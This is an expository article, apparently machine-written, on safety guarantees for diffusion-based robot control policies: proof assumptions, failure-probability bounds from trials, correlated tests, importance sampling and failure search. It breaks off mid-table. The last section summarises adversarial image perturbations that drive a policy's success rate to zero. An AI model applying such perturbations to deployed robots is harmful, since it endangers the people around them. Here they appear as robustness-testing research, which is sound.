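# Worst-case guarantees for diffusion policies in safety-critical control

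## What a diffusion policy is and what a guarantee about it states

A diffusion policy is a program that controls a machine by turning random noise into actions. It uses a neural network trained on recorded examples. At each decision, the network receives the latest sensor readings and a random sample, then removes noise from the sample step by step until a usable command remains, such as a target position for a robot's gripper, a steering angle, or a drug dose. The technique comes from image generation. Researchers have since applied it to robot arms, legged robots, vehicles and medical treatment, largely because it works well for tasks that people solve in several different ways.

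In many of these uses, a single bad command can injure someone. A guarantee is stronger than a good test record because it is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a certain failure cannot happen or has at most a stated probability. Diffusion policies do not come with one. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as black boxes that need outside safety mechanisms because they cannot guarantee safe behaviour. Even with these mechanisms, a proof can draw only on the assumptions and structure that engineers wrote into the problem. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), makes this point about learned controllers in general.

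### From noise to an action

Training starts by spoiling good examples. Let $A^0$ be a short sequence of actions from a demonstration (an action chunk), and let $k$ run from 1 to $K$, from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. The recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, produces the noisy version at level $k$ in one go:

$$A^k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

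Here $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ is the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_k$ of fixed numbers just below 1. As $k$ grows, the example shrinks and the noise grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels for images, and with their settings the example shrinks to about 0.6 per cent of its original size by the last level.

The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy chunk, the level $k$ and the observation $o$, and has to output the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error:

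$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\;\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(A^k,o,k)\rVert^2\;\right]$$

The average runs over demonstrations, noise levels and noise draws. Some implementations predict the clean example instead, which is mathematically equivalent, as the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

To generate an action, the program draws pure noise $A^K$ and applies the following step for $k=K,\dots,1$:

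$$A^{k-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(A^k-\frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(A^k,o,k)\right)+\sigma_k z$$

The bracket subtracts a portion of the estimated noise, the factor in front undoes some of the shrinking, and $\sigma_k z$ adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step. Ho and colleagues' network did not take the observation $o$ as an input. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) added it in *Diffusion Policy*, which gave the method its name in robotics. Flow-matching policies learn a velocity that carries the noise to an action, and Römer and colleagues count them as diffusion policies too.

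The starting sample and the fresh noise are both random, so one observation can lead to different actions. In the Push-T task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on the left or the right. Chi and colleagues' policy learned both routes and committed to one in each run. A simpler model that fits a single Gaussian to such data puts most of its probability between the two routes, where no demonstrator went. The ability to learn both routes is the method's main attraction, but it complicates proofs. Because the policy is a distribution over actions, a proof must either hold for every random draw or include the randomness of the draws in the risk.

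### One control cycle

Such a system has two kinds of steps, the denoising steps and the time steps at which the machine acts. On the real Push-T robot, each cycle begins with images from the two most recent time steps. The policy draws a random sample, denoises it in 16 iterations, and returns 16 actions. Training used 100 noise levels, but a faster sampler skips most of them. The robot executes the first six actions, at ten per second, and discards the rest. The cycle then starts again with new images, which show the block's new position.

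For 0.6 seconds, then, the arm follows commands based on old images, and any claim about safety has to cover that interval. Chi and colleagues varied its length in simulation and found that eight steps worked best for most tasks. Executing one action at a time made it harder to keep successive actions consistent, while long chunks made the robot slow to react.

The Push-T policy outputs actions, whereas a diffusion planner outputs a trajectory of future states. Diffuser, which Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, denoises states and actions together, executes the first action and then plans again. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) generated only states, because motor torques change abruptly and are hard to model. The controller still needs actions to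 execute, so their Decision Diffuser uses an additional network, an inverse dynamics model, to estimate the action that leads from one state to the next. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports that this approach beat joint generation in deterministic environments but lost its advantage as the environment became more random.

A safety proof can cover the plan a diffusion policy generates without covering the robot's actual motion. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) alters the denoising so that every state in the generated plan provably meets a safety constraint. Whether the robot reaches those states depends on the controller that follows the plan, and *SafeDiffuser* leaves safety between the plan's discrete points to a lower-level controller with its own constraints.

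Training aims differ as well. In imitation learning the network reproduces an expert, and the noise-prediction loss is all it needs. Offline reinforcement learning starts from a fixed log of past behaviour, perhaps mediocre, with a reward attached to each step, and tries to do better than whoever produced the log. The noise-prediction loss cannot achieve this alone, as Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) point out in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They minimise

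$$L(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $Q$ is a learned estimate of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The estimate is least reliable for actions that the log does not contain, and naive methods drift towards exactly those actions because $Q$ overrates them. The denoising term holds the policy near the log. Neither objective contains a safety requirement unless someone builds one into the data or the reward.

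### The system, the safe set and the disturbances

A proof about the machine, as opposed to the network, needs a model of how the machine responds. Control theorists write it as

$$x'=f(x,u,w)$$

with $x$ the current state (positions, speeds), $u$ the command, $w$ everything the controller does not choose, and $x'$ the next state. When the policy supplies $u$ from observations of $x$, the result is the closed-loop system. The disturbance set $W$ fixes which values of $w$ count: gusts, changes in friction, errors in the model, other people's movements. The safe set $S$ contains the states that satisfy the safety requirement. Engineers usually write it as $S=\{x: h(x)\ge 0\}$, where $h$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The model and the disturbance set together mark out the operating conditions under which a guarantee is meant to hold, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put it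 in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Outside them the proof is silent.

A system can be in $S$ now and still be unable to avoid leaving it. A car heading towards a wall 20 metres away at 20 metres per second will hit it, because even hard braking on a dry road takes 25 metres. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore separates the states that meet the constraint now from the smaller set in which a controller with limited brakes can keep the system for all time. For Oh and colleagues, the largest such set contains every state from which *some* policy keeps the system out of failure under all allowed disturbances, but a given diffusion policy may not be that policy. A proof about a deployed machine therefore has to fix the controller first. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) does this by defining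 a set for a particular control law, under which the system stays in the set from every start in it, for all time and all allowed disturbances.

### Four kinds of claim and one car

Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second when its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle 55 metres ahead. The car carries out the half second of commands left in its current action chunk, travelling 10 metres, and then brakes fully. Braking takes another 25 metres on a dry road (8 m/s²), 40 on a wet one (5 m/s²) and 100 on ice (2 m/s²).

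Worst-case safety is the claim that

$$\forall x_0\in X_0,\;\; \forall w_0,w_1,\dots\in W,\;\; \forall t\ge 0:\quad x_t\in S$$

where $X_0$ is the set of allowed starting states. For a diffusion policy the claim must also hold for every random draw. If $W$ covers dry and wet roads, the car needs at most 50 metres and the claim is true. If $W$ includes ice, the car needs 110 metres and the claim is false. Nothing about the car has changed.

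A bound on failure probability has the form

$$P\left(\exists\, t\le T:\; x_t\notin S\right)\le\delta$$

with the probability taken over starting states, disturbances and the policy's own draws, under a stated distribution. If one approach in 10,000 is icy and all others end well, the car satisfies this bound with $\delta=1/1000$, even though it fails the worst-case claim with ice included. It matters what the probability attaches to. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic constraint time step by time step. A 99.9 per cent chance of safety at each step sounds strict, but over 1,000 independent steps it leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation.

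Stability concerns a target state $x^*$. For every tolerance $\epsilon>0$ there must be a radius $r>0$ such that

$$\lVert x_0-x^*\rVert<r\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert x_t-x^*\rVert<\epsilon\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0$$

and asymptotic stability adds that $x_t$ converges to $x^*$. The usual proof finds a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along the motion. Now give the car a controller that aims to stop two metres short of the obstacle, overshoots by three and backs up. In the equations, which contain no crash, the motion converges nicely. On the road the car has hit the obstacle. A car that halts anywhere between 5 and 20 metres short, never twice in the same place, has the opposite profile: always safe, and not asymptotically stable about any target.

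The remaining claim bounds a measure of risk, commonly

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(\ell)\le c$$

where $\ell$ is a loss and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is its average over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. Let the loss be impact speed. On ice the car hits the obstacle at 14.8 metres per second, about 53 kilometres per hour. Icy approaches make up a tenth of the worst thousandth, so the average there is about 1.5 metres per second. A limit of 1 metre per second rules this car out, although it passed the probability bound. Another car that collides twice as often, but always at walking pace (1 metre per second), scores 0.2 and passes. In one direction the two claims do connect: if the average safety margin over the worst fraction $\tau$ is still non-negative, the system is safe with probability at least $1-\tau$, as *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control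 Barrier Functions* (2025) sets out.

A car that never leaves the garage satisfies every safety claim here but does not perform its task. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, separates maintaining task performance under disturbances from keeping risk within limits, and a proof of one is not evidence for the other.

### Why a low loss excludes no action

The training loss is an average, so a low value limits how often large errors occur but not which cases they occur in. If the mean squared error is 0.01, at most 1 per cent of cases can have a squared error of 1 or more. The icy approaches make up one in 10,000 cases, so each could have a squared error of 10 and together they would add only 0.001 to the mean. The loss also measures error in predicted noise, averaged over the demonstrations, rather than distance to an obstacle in the states the machine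 will visit.

The weighting of noise levels in the training loss also matters. Ho and colleagues derived their simple loss by dropping the weights from a likelihood bound, which gave the least noisy levels less influence and improved their images. In control, those levels determine the exact value of the command, so it is doubtful that the same weighting suits a brake.

The loss does determine the action in a case Chi and colleagues consider, where the system is linear and the expert's command is a fixed linear function of the state, $u=-Gx$. With one-step prediction, a network that minimises the loss exactly makes the deterministic sampler return $-Gx$, so the closed loop is as stable as it was under the expert. They offer this as a sanity check. A proof by this route would need the exact minimum, which finite training on a finite data set does not reach.

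Clipping gives a hard but modest bound. Chi and colleagues scale most action coordinates so that the demonstrations span the interval from −1 to 1, and the sampler clips its prediction to that interval at every denoising iteration. For those coordinates, no random draw can produce a command outside the demonstrated range. This worst-case guarantee covers $u$ but does not restrict $x$. Full acceleration towards the obstacle is allowed if any demonstration includes full acceleration, and so is combining hard steering with high speed, even if no demonstrator did so.

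Clipping can even remove the action that would have prevented a collision. If the demonstrators never braked harder than 4 m/s², the clipped policy cannot either. The car then needs 60 metres to stop on a dry road and hits an obstacle that full braking would have avoided by 20 metres.

Chi and colleagues relied on separate controllers, not clipping, for safety on their hardware. On the Push-T robot, the controller capped the gripper's speed at 0.43 metres per second and confined its position to a region above the table. On the two-armed robot, it enforced joint limits and kept the arms from hitting the table or each other. These limits act on the motion, so they come closer than clipping to a claim about $x$, but enforcing them requires a model of the robot.

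### What to ask of a guarantee

A claim that a diffusion policy is "provably safe" should specify the system model, the initial states and disturbances it covers, the property it establishes, and how long that property holds. Römer and colleagues are unusually clear about these for their safety filter, which slows or stops a robot along the path the policy generates. Their model assumes that the robot follows its intended trajectory with bounded error. The robot starts in a safe configuration, and the disturbances include people and objects with limited speed and acceleration, which sensors locate with bounded error and delay. The property does not include finishing the task and has two versions: either the robot stands still whenever contact is possible, or any contact stays below an energy threshold for pain and injury.

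The guarantee holds indefinitely because the filter always keeps a verified stopping motion in reserve and the proof carries over from each safety step to the next. Probabilistic guarantees are harder to extend over unlimited time. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) starts from a bound on the probability of ever failing, calls it intractable to verify over an infinite horizon, and instead uses a backup policy that keeps the system in a suitable set with high probability. If every step carries the same independent chance of failure, however small, the probability of never failing approaches zero as the machine keeps running, so a probability bound cannot be interpreted without a time horizon.

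## What a success rate can show about rare failures

In a test episode, the robot starts from some arrangement of objects and acts until it finishes or runs out of time, and an observer records a success or a failure. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) calls the fraction of successes the dominant metric in the field. Researchers can use this fraction to bound the probability that an episode fails, but when failures are rare, doing so takes far more trials than most laboratories run.

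### A record without failures

Let $p$ be the probability that an episode fails, and treat the episodes as independent trials with the same $p$. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record has only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

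The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05=2.996$. If the true failure probability is higher than $p_{\max}$, the tester's record had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 episodes if the true failure probability equals the bound.

| Trials, no failures | Upper bound on failure probability | $3/n$ | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 episodes at that bound |
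|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | almost certain |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | almost certain |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

So 1,000 perfect episodes cannot exclude a failure rate at which the next 1,000 would very probably contain a failure.

To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the tester needs about 4,740 trials. Gao and colleagues describe an automated test cell that completes about 850 drawer-task episodes a day. At that pace, a bound of one in 1,000 takes three and a half days, and a bound of one in a million takes almost ten years. The same rule, applied to miles instead of episodes, explains why road tests alone are a slow way to show that a vehicle is safe.

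Risk accumulates over episodes just as it does over time steps, so a 99.9 per cent success rate leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent episodes. The test cell would run that many in little more than a day. To keep the risk over 1,000 episodes to 1 per cent, the failure probability must be about one in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or 300 for every episode of planned use.

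### What current tests report

When a robot test contains failures, as most do, the tester needs the general form of the bound. The standard version is the success probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a 5 per cent chance. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter version, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes to remove the slack caused by whole-number counts. Because this number is random, two analysts with the same data can get slightly different bounds.

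One experiment tested a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects on the table, none of them red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, or 76 per cent. The 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its success probability is 64.1 per cent, so a user who requires at least 60 per cent could accept the policy on this evidence. For safety, the relevant figure is the corresponding upper bound on its failure probability, which is 35.9 per cent.

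Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of a continuous score, such as accumulated reward. The simplest bound of this type has a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, which is about 17 percentage points for 50 trials, and theirs is a little tighter. With a margin that wide, a bound from 50 trials doesn't limit how bad the worst sixth of outcomes could be, which is the part of the distribution that CVaR measures.

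Fifty trials is a lot for this field. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of the 89 that ran a real robot, 19 do not state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a count per task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 72 to 100 per cent for ten successes in ten trials. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) ran ten simulated episodes per task and warns that this leaves a rate near 90 per cent uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way.

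Larger tests still leave wide intervals. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 real trials per task. Its diffusion-policy baseline, DP3, assembled a gear in 4 of them, which gives an interval of 5.3 to 29.7 per cent for the success rate. The best method succeeded in 25, with an interval of 66.4 to 92.7 per cent.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, has the most careful protocol among these. The team evaluated diffusion-based policies with 50 real and 200 simulated episodes per task, policy and condition. The policies ran in random order, and the evaluators did not know which one they were watching. To compare policies, the team set the difficulty of the tasks to aim for success rates around 50 per cent, where differences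 between policies are easiest to detect. This design is sensible for comparison but provides little information about rare failures. Even a policy that passed all 200 simulated episodes would have an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on its failure rate. Each result also applies only to the trained network tested, so a team that retrains its policy must repeat the evaluation.

Newer statistical methods reduce the number of trials needed for a comparison. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines tests that can stop early with scores for partial progress. Abuelsamen cites a case from the paper in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. A similar reduction is unlikely for rare collisions, because a run can receive a full progress score until it collides.

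### Seven collisions in a million simulations

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) simulated a quadcopter moving in two dimensions past an obstacle, along a path of 100 time steps. The path came from a neural ODE, which is a learned planner but not a diffusion model, and a small neural network steered the quadcopter along it. The same statistical reasoning applies to any planner. In one million random simulations, the quadcopter hit the obstacle seven times.

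At a rate of seven in a million, the chance that 1,000 trials show no collision is

$$(1-0.000007)^{1000}\approx 0.993$$

If a policy's true collision rate is 7 per million trials, about 993 of 1,000 teams that each ran 1,000 trials would report no collisions. With 100,000 trials each, about half still would. A team needs about 428,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collision. Even if a team saw seven collisions in a million trials, the 95 per cent interval for the rate would run from 2.8 to 14.4 per million.

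A team with 1,000 collision-free trials could correctly state an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the collision rate, and the estimated rate is more than 400 times lower. But the team would be wrong to conclude that the quadcopter cannot collide, because a fleet making 1,000 such flights a day would have a collision about every five months. Nath and colleagues' verification method flagged the possible collision without sampling. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and corrects for it, can estimate such rates with fewer runs.

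More trials would have solved this team's problem, but they do not help when the trials are correlated, when the test conditions differ from those of use, or when the success criterion leaves out safety. Much of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' advice concerns these faults. They recommend that testers write down the success criterion beforehand and have someone else score the runs. They also recommend using image overlays to match starting arrangements, alternating the policies without telling the evaluator which is running, and reporting counts along with a description of the failures. Abuelsamen agrees with all of this advice but points out that it sets no minimum number of trials, and proposes about 100 real trials to estimate a single success rate. That narrows the interval to ten percentage points either way, still far too wide to measure a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

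### Correlated trials

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies succeeded every time from three arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Repeats from the same arrangement therefore added little information, so the 25 runs per policy were much less informative than 25 independent trials.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains for groups of similar test prompts given to language models:

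$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If 1,000 episodes without a failure comprise 50 from each of 20 arrangements, a correlation of 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 169 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to roughly 1.8 per cent. If the arrangement fully determines the outcome, they are equivalent to 20 trials and the bound is 13.9 per cent. Strictly, the formula describes the variance of an estimated rate, so it is an approximation when no failures have been observed.

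A record with no failures also makes the correlation hard to measure. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow instructions, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and then starting states within them. When all 200 episodes have the same result, every resample gives the same rate, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. In that case the study uses a standard interval, which treats the episodes as independent.

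Two counting errors have a similar effect. The first is counting each step of an episode as a separate trial. Gao and colleagues stress that a 1,000-step episode is one trial, because its steps share a start and a history. The second is testing until the results look good, which Vincent and colleagues list among the practices that invalidate their bounds. A policy that fails one time in five has only a 1.2 per cent chance of passing its first 20 trials, but a tester who keeps going will see 20 passes in a row after about 430 episodes on average. Reporting only that streak would give an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the failure rate, below the true rate of 20 per cent. Tests designed for early stopping avoid this error by accounting for each time the tester checks the results.

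### Test conditions unlike those of use

The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. When Vincent and colleagues placed a second red object in view, the ice-pouring policy's successes fell from 38 in 50 trials to 4 in 50. The robot tended to move towards the red cup but often failed to grasp it.

Suppose a policy fails only when a second red object is present, and a laboratory without one records 1,000 trials without a failure. The laboratory's upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3 per cent. If one episode in 100 in actual use includes a second red object, and the policy fails in 92 per cent of those, the real failure rate is 0.92 per cent, about three times the bound. Further trials in the same laboratory would lower the bound without changing the real failure rate.

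People are poor at predicting which changes will affect a policy's performance. Vincent and colleagues recoloured objects in five simulated tasks performed by diffusion policies. A lime-green can on a beige floor seriously reduced performance, while a blue cube made little difference, and they could not tell why. Some changes also go unnoticed. One shirt-folding policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same four arrangements. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about one in 4,400.

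Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but its success rates can differ from those on the real robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. That simulator underestimated the policy's success rate, and another could overestimate it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a way to correct simulated scores using paired real trials. The correction's uncertainty depends on the real trials and sets a minimum width for the final interval. In one of the paper's experiments, with 60 pairs and more than 2,100 additional simulations, more simulation could not have narrowed the interval below that minimum.

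### Successes that were not safe

In an example by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot had to place an energy bar on a tray. A run counted as a success if the bar ended up on the tray and the tray on the table. The researchers state openly that collisions with other items did not count as failures. This criterion suits a study of task performance, but a robot could score 100 per cent under it while hitting something in every run.

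This problem also occurs in practice. Yang and colleagues show an episode that their benchmark scores as a success although the robot also grabbed the wrong object, so their software logs wrong grasps and gripper collisions separately. Römer and colleagues likewise found robot runs that completed the task but were unsafe. Conversely, a run can fail without being unsafe. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, one of the TRI LBM Team's policies never moved from its starting pose, which lowered its success rate but endangered nothing. A tester who wants a bound on collisions therefore has to count them directly.

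The failure count also has to be accurate. The TRI LBM Team rechecked about 27 per cent of its nearly 2,700 real-world episodes and found disagreements over success in 2.31 per cent of them. Errors at this rate hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed half the time, but they far outnumber the failures of a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes. If observers miss half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ episodes with no recorded failures doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

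### When trials do support a guarantee

A tester can remedy all these faults by setting the number of trials in advance, freezing the network, drawing every starting state independently from the distribution of conditions in use, and counting each violation of the safety requirement as a failure. If $n$ trials then produce no failures, the result is a probabilistic guarantee: with 95 per cent confidence, an episode from that distribution fails with probability at most $3/n$.

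Unlike proofs about the network, Vincent and colleagues' statistical bounds require no knowledge of the policy, the robot or the physics, and they do not loosen as the observations become more complex. Nath and colleagues report that tools that verify neural networks directly can handle a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters. The randomness of denoising needs no special treatment either, as long as each trial uses fresh noise. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes 2.3 times as many trials, whereas each tenfold reduction in the failure probability takes ten times as many. The hardest condition to meet is probably that the trials be drawn from the conditions the robot will face in use, since nobody has a list of the situations it will encounter next year.

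Even a test that met every condition would not give a worst-case guarantee, which has to hold for starting states and disturbances that random trials almost never produce. Suppose that at each of the quadcopter's 100 time steps a gust pushes it either towards the obstacle or away from it, independently and with equal probability. All 100 gusts would push it towards the obstacle in about one of every $10^{30}$ runs. A steady wind would produce that sequence on the first flight, and the guarantee has to cover it if the disturbance set allows a gust towards the obstacle at every step.

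One collision from an allowed start, under allowed disturbances, refutes a worst-case guarantee, but seven collisions in a million runs are compatible with a guarantee that the probability of failure is at most one in 10,000.

Trials could support a worst-case claim if the tester also knew what happens between the tested cases, for example from a proven limit on how fast the outcome changes with the starting state. The obstacle would then be the number of cases to test. Nath and colleagues' three-dimensional quadcopter model has 12 state variables, so a grid with ten values for each has $10^{12}$ starting states, even without varying the gusts.

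## Searching for rare failures and detecting them at run time

Almost every random trial ends well. Testers can instead choose dangerous cases in a simulator, and a monitor can detect signs of failure while the robot is working. Both approaches catch failures that random trials would miss, but neither provides a worst-case guarantee.

### Importance sampling

A test case $x$ comprises a starting state, the disturbances and the policy's random draws. Let $p(x)$ be its probability in real use and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it. Importance sampling corrects for the difference with a weight, and Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, write the estimated failure probability as

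$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbb 1[x_i\text{ fails}],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a car meets ice on one approach in 10,000 and always collides there. The tester makes each of 1,000 simulated approaches icy with probability 0.5. Each icy run has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so about 500 collisions give $\hat\mu=500\times0.0002/1000=0.0001$, the correct rate, with a standard error of about 3 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling needs $(1-\mu)/(\mu\epsilon^2)$ runs for a relative error $\epsilon$, or about ten million runs for the same 3 per cent error. For a failure probability of one in a billion, Corso and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent error requires $10^{11}$ ordinary runs.

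Suppose the car also collides when low sun blinds its camera, which happens on three approaches in 10,000, none of them icy. The true collision rate is then 4 in 10,000. The tester doesn't know about the sun, so low sun appears in the non-icy runs only as often as it does in reality. There is an 86 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 runs contains it. In that case the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate, and the estimated standard error is still about 3 per cent. If one run does contain low sun, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 21 in 10,000. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions of the experiment, but the tester runs it only once.

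Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the error can be much larger and just as hard to notice. In their example, a system fails when a Gaussian variable is very high or very low, but the tester knows about only one of these cases. If failures occur above 4 and below −3, the true probability of failure is about 0.0014. A tester who knows only about the failures above 4 centres the draws on 4 and almost never samples below −3, so the estimate settles near 0.00003, about 44 times too low, with a small measured error.

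One way to get an upper bound on the probability of failure is to learn a region that contains every failure and estimate the probability of that region. The proof assumes that any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This assumption is doubtful for a diffusion policy, because a stronger push might send the robot around the other side of an obstacle, where it is safe.

Long runs also make the weights vary more, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its time steps. The quadcopter, for example, meets a gust towards or away from the obstacle at each of 100 steps. If the tester raises the chance of a gust towards the obstacle from 0.5 to 0.6, a run with 60 such gusts has a weight of 0.13 and a run with 50 has a weight of 7.7. Neither run is unusual under the tester's sampling, but the second counts almost 60 times as much as the first, so a few runs can dominate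 the estimate. Corso and colleagues reduce this effect by combining several sampling distributions. If half of the draws come from the natural distribution, no weight can exceed 2.

### An early driving example

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway. The tested car shared the road with five others controlled by models trained on recorded human traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a very low threshold. They searched for a good sampling distribution by repeatedly simulating a batch of runs and shifting the distribution towards the most dangerous ones. Neither of the two driving policies they tested was a diffusion policy, but the method only requires observing a policy's behaviour, not access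 to its internals.

The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For a policy that used laser range measurements, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 19.8 dangerous events per million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of ordinary runs gave 20, with a standard error of 14.1. But the search had taken another 500,000 simulations, and 600,000 ordinary runs would have reduced the standard error to about 5. For a camera-based policy, the search took only 20,000 simulations and was worthwhile, because 50,000 weighted runs had a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for the same number of ordinary runs.

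In the dangerous runs, the other cars tended to box in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20 per cent faster. Many of the events were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the car's centre, which made sideswipes score as more dangerous than rear-end crashes. They also point out that the estimated probability is only as meaningful as the traffic model behind it. If real drivers cut in more often than those in the model, the weights are wrong, even if the collisions are realistic.

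### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

An engineer repairing a policy may care more about finding its failures than about their exact probability. A search without weights is simpler, but it can find only one kind of failure. Corso and colleagues show this for adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. On a simulated pendulum, it repeatedly found one way of falling over and missed the others.

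A newer method, from *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), maps the conditions under which failures occur. It first spreads 20,000 simulated pick-and-place runs evenly over properties such as friction, object mass and the number of obstacles. It then adds 10,000 runs under conditions where the robot succeeded between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. Kim used the runs from one robot arm to fit a model that predicts failure. Given one failed and one successful run, the model assigns the failed one a higher risk 78 per cent of the time, up from 75.4 per cent without the extra 10,000 runs.

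That gain is modest, and the method looks for conditions in which failure is common, so it could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Kim also ran the search on a scripted controller, not a diffusion policy.

In a separate test, Kim evaluated GR00T N1.6, a robot model that generates its actions by diffusion. It succeeded in 97.65 per cent of runs in the simulator used for its training data but in none of 68 scenarios in another simulator. Kim attributes this to differences in rendering, physics and scenes. The interface between the models and that simulator may also explain part of the result, because all seven learned models in the test scored zero and Kim suspects that a mismatch in the scale of the actions caused one model's collisions.

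As with ordinary trials, one failure within the stated sets refutes a worst-case guarantee, provided the simulator is accurate in that case. A search that finds no failure does not prove the guarantee, because untested cases may still fail.

### Small changes to camera images

Studies of adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes designed to make a network fail, illustrate this asymmetry. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, tested policies that Chi and colleagues had released, changing each pixel by at most 3 per cent of its range. In simulation, a policy that assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it succeeded in 86 per cent of 50 runs with clean images and in 82 per cent with random noise. When the same designed perturbation was added to every frame, it never succeeded. A policy that lifts a block was more robust, and its success rate fell from 100 per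 cent to between 80 and 94 per cent.

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) allowed changes of up to 6.25 per cent and also tried perturbations designed for one policy on another. The table gives the diffusion policy's success rates on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a rod.

| Images the diffusion policy received | Lift | Can | Square |
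|---|---|---|---|
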